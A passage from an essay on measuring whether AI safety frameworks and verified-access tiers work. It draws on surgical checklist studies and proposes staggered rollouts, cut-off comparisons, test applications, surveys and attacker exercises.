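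Each criterion received a score from 0 to 100%, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would score 54%. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 rewrite.

The grades help identify missing promises. For example, none of the companies scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified. Repeated grading could also show whether a company is weakening its rules.

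But the grades don't measure whether the rules prevent harm or obstruct useful work. A company can break its promises or do more than it promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying model report, despite having committed to share evaluation results. They also graded whether a document contains a process without judging how good the process is. A company could get a high score for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

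Rankings also depend on what the grader reads. In this study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but another assessment that looked beyond the frameworks gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. To test whether a higher grade leads to less harm, researchers would have to compare grades with outcomes such as missed misuse. Twelve companies with very different models and customers are too few for a convincing comparison.

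### What two studies of surgical checklists teach

Hospitals have studied how the World Health Organization's surgical checklist affects deaths and injuries. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Every patient gets the same questions, so the checklist isn't tiered, but the research on it shows how a promising result can fail to appear on a larger scale.

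*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison after Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

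| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Size of the groups before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Source of the results | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | Administrative health records |

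The small falls in Ontario could easily be due to chance. The study's results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise in the odds of death, which rules out a fall of nearly half like the one in the earlier study.

Poor use of the checklist is a plausible explanation. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Staff at a Dutch hospital fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations, even though it was mandatory. Haynes and colleagues checked whether staff carried out six safety steps, and the share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. Without a similar check in Ontario, nobody can tell whether the checklist was ineffective or staff marked steps as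 done without doing them.

The eight hospitals also had more help than Ontario's. Each had a local project leader, a visit from the researchers and information about its own weaknesses. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals used an educational programme. Staff at the eight hospitals knew researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not affect the fall in complications, but staff without an observer still knew about the study.

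The hospitals' starting points differed too. In the 2009 study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at hospitals in poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% at those in richer countries, though the fall in richer countries could be due to chance. The different starting points may explain some of the difference in deaths. They explain the difference in complications less well, since complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the hospitals in richer countries. Ontario's administrative records may have missed some complications, but they are unlikely to have missed many deaths.

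Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after, so other changes over time could have affected either result. A comparison group helps account for such changes. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, describes research by Ramsay and colleagues in Scotland, where surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms with no similar improvement among other patients. This makes a general improvement in hospital care a less likely explanation. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall.

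A comparison group can also mislead. At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death were 77% lower than before for patients with a completed checklist and 57% higher for those without one. Urbach and colleagues attribute much of the increase to differences between the patients. For example, staff may have skipped the checklist in emergencies. An AI developer that found less misuse among verified users would likewise be wrong to attribute the whole difference to verification, because people willing to show a passport were probably less likely to misuse the system to begin with.

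### Introducing a tier in stages

One way to avoid this mistake is to have every group start the checklist, but at different times and in random order, so that the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used this design to test the surgical checklist in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015). They found a robust fall in complications and time in hospital, and some fall in deaths. The checklist can therefore work, which makes it more likely that the disappointing result in Ontario came from how the checklist was introduced there.

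An AI developer could do the same with a verified tier. Suppose 40 universities qualify, and the developer admits ten at random each month. In the first month, wrongful blocks fall from 20 to 8 per 1,000 requests at the universities with access. They also fall from 20 to 14 at those still waiting, because the developer updated its classifier for everyone. The tier therefore accounts for a reduction of 6, not the 12 found by a simple before-and-after comparison. Comparing against a group that is still waiting matters even more for AI companies than for hospitals, because AI companies change their models and safeguards so often.

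The developer should randomise whole universities instead of individuals, because colleagues can share accounts and answers. Staggering admission makes sense when a tier has limited reviewing capacity, because some applicants have to wait anyway. It is harder to justify if the developer could safely admit everyone at once, or if the waiting group includes defenders under attack.

The trial can't measure what happens to people outside it. Attackers may need months to learn how to get into the new tier, and by then no waiting group will be left for comparison. The trial also measures the tier only as the developer ran it with 40 carefully supported universities. A later expansion to thousands could produce weaker results, as Ontario's did.

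### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

When a score determines the tier, researchers can compare systems just above and just below the cutoff. Under Canada's questionnaire, a system that scores 49% and one that scores 51% are probably about equally risky, but only the second needs a person to make the final decision. If systems just above 50% make noticeably fewer wrong decisions, the extra duties are probably the reason. Researchers could use the same comparison to estimate how much the duties delay projects or cause people to abandon them.

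This method provides little evidence about cases far from the cutoff. Human decision-makers may make no difference at 51% but prevent terrible mistakes at 90%. The method also needs many cases and a fine-grained score, so it doesn't suit a scheme that only rates systems as low, moderate or high. OpenAI and Anthropic could use it for their access programmes only if their reviewers gave each applicant a numerical score.

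The comparison fails if people adjust their answers to stay below the cut-off, since the systems on either side are then no longer alike. Researchers should first check whether scores cluster just below it. If 200 systems score within a few points of the cut-off, about half should be on each side, so 130 below and 70 above would be very suspicious. The check is weak with only 18 systems, the number Canada had published by spring 2024. Even if all 18 were near the cut-off, chance alone would put 12 or more below it about one time in eight.

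Scores clustered just below a tier's threshold can reflect real improvements as well as cheating. A department that removes personal data from its system to reach a lower tier adds to the cluster, and the scheme is meant to encourage this. To separate real improvements from changes in wording, researchers would need the first version of each questionnaire and evidence about the system itself. Cheating can also occur without clustering, since a department can understate its score by 20 points and land far from the threshold.

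### Sending test applicants

Researchers can measure both kinds of review error by submitting test applications. To look for unfair treatment, they submit pairs that differ in a single feature, such as the applicant's country or employer size. They can also submit applications with warning signs that a careful reviewer should notice, to see whether the review misses misuse. US government investigators used this method when they sent a study of a made-up medical device to three review boards.

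Researchers would need roughly 300 applications of each kind to reliably detect a difference between approval rates of 80% and 70%. Even if reviewers turn away all 60 dangerous applicants in a small test, the true rate of missed misuse could still be about 5%.

Test applicants take up reviewers' time, and using false identity documents may be illegal. The developer's senior staff would have to agree to the test without telling the reviewers. In the fairness tests, real professionals could apply under their own names, which would avoid some of these problems.

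A test like this can't show how many real attackers apply or how good their disguises are. A state intelligence agency can create a convincing company with real employees, which a research team can't. The test also doesn't measure deterrence, because testers apply no matter what the form asks, while many real attackers may give up when they see an identity check.

### Asking people who did not apply

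To find legitimate users who never applied, researchers have to start from a list the developer did not compile, such as a professional society's membership roll.

Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 eligible researchers, of whom 300 applied and 270 got access. The developer can report an approval rate of 90%, although only 27% of eligible researchers have access. Of the 700 who didn't apply, suppose 400 had no use for the tier, 200 gave up because of the form, and 100 had never heard of it. Then about 300 people missed something they might have valued. A shorter form could help those who gave up, but reaching those who had never heard of the tier requires better publicity.

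The researchers should also ask what people used instead, since this is one of the few ways to learn whether they switched to models with fewer safeguards. People who were annoyed by the form may be more likely to respond, and some will exaggerate what they lost. To check their answers, the developer could offer a random half of the non-applicants help with the form and see how many then apply and what they use the access for. This would resemble the experiment in Ethiopia in which an employer paid people to apply.

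Surveys are useless for measuring how many attackers a tier deters. People planning crimes won't answer, or won't answer truthfully.

### Rare disasters

None of these designs can show directly whether a tier makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose one set of rules leaves a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another leaves 2%. If researchers could watch two separate worlds for ten years, one under each set, there would be a 74% chance of no disaster in either, so the records would probably look the same even though the second set is twice as dangerous.

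Developers can still measure the steps that come before a disaster. In an exercise, they could count how many test attackers get access, how many of them the monitoring catches, and how long staff take to close the accounts. If half get access and monitoring catches 90% of those, 5% of all the test attackers get through. Halving that figure would be a real improvement if actual attackers resemble the testers.

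Converting the 5% into a risk of catastrophe requires estimating how many capable attackers will try and how likely the model's help is to turn a failed attempt into a successful one. Experts will disagree about both numbers, possibly by a factor of a hundred or more. In the invented example, a difference that large turned the verified tier from a good idea into a bad one. A developer should therefore publish its estimates along with its test results, so others can see which of its choices depend on measurements and which depend on guesses.
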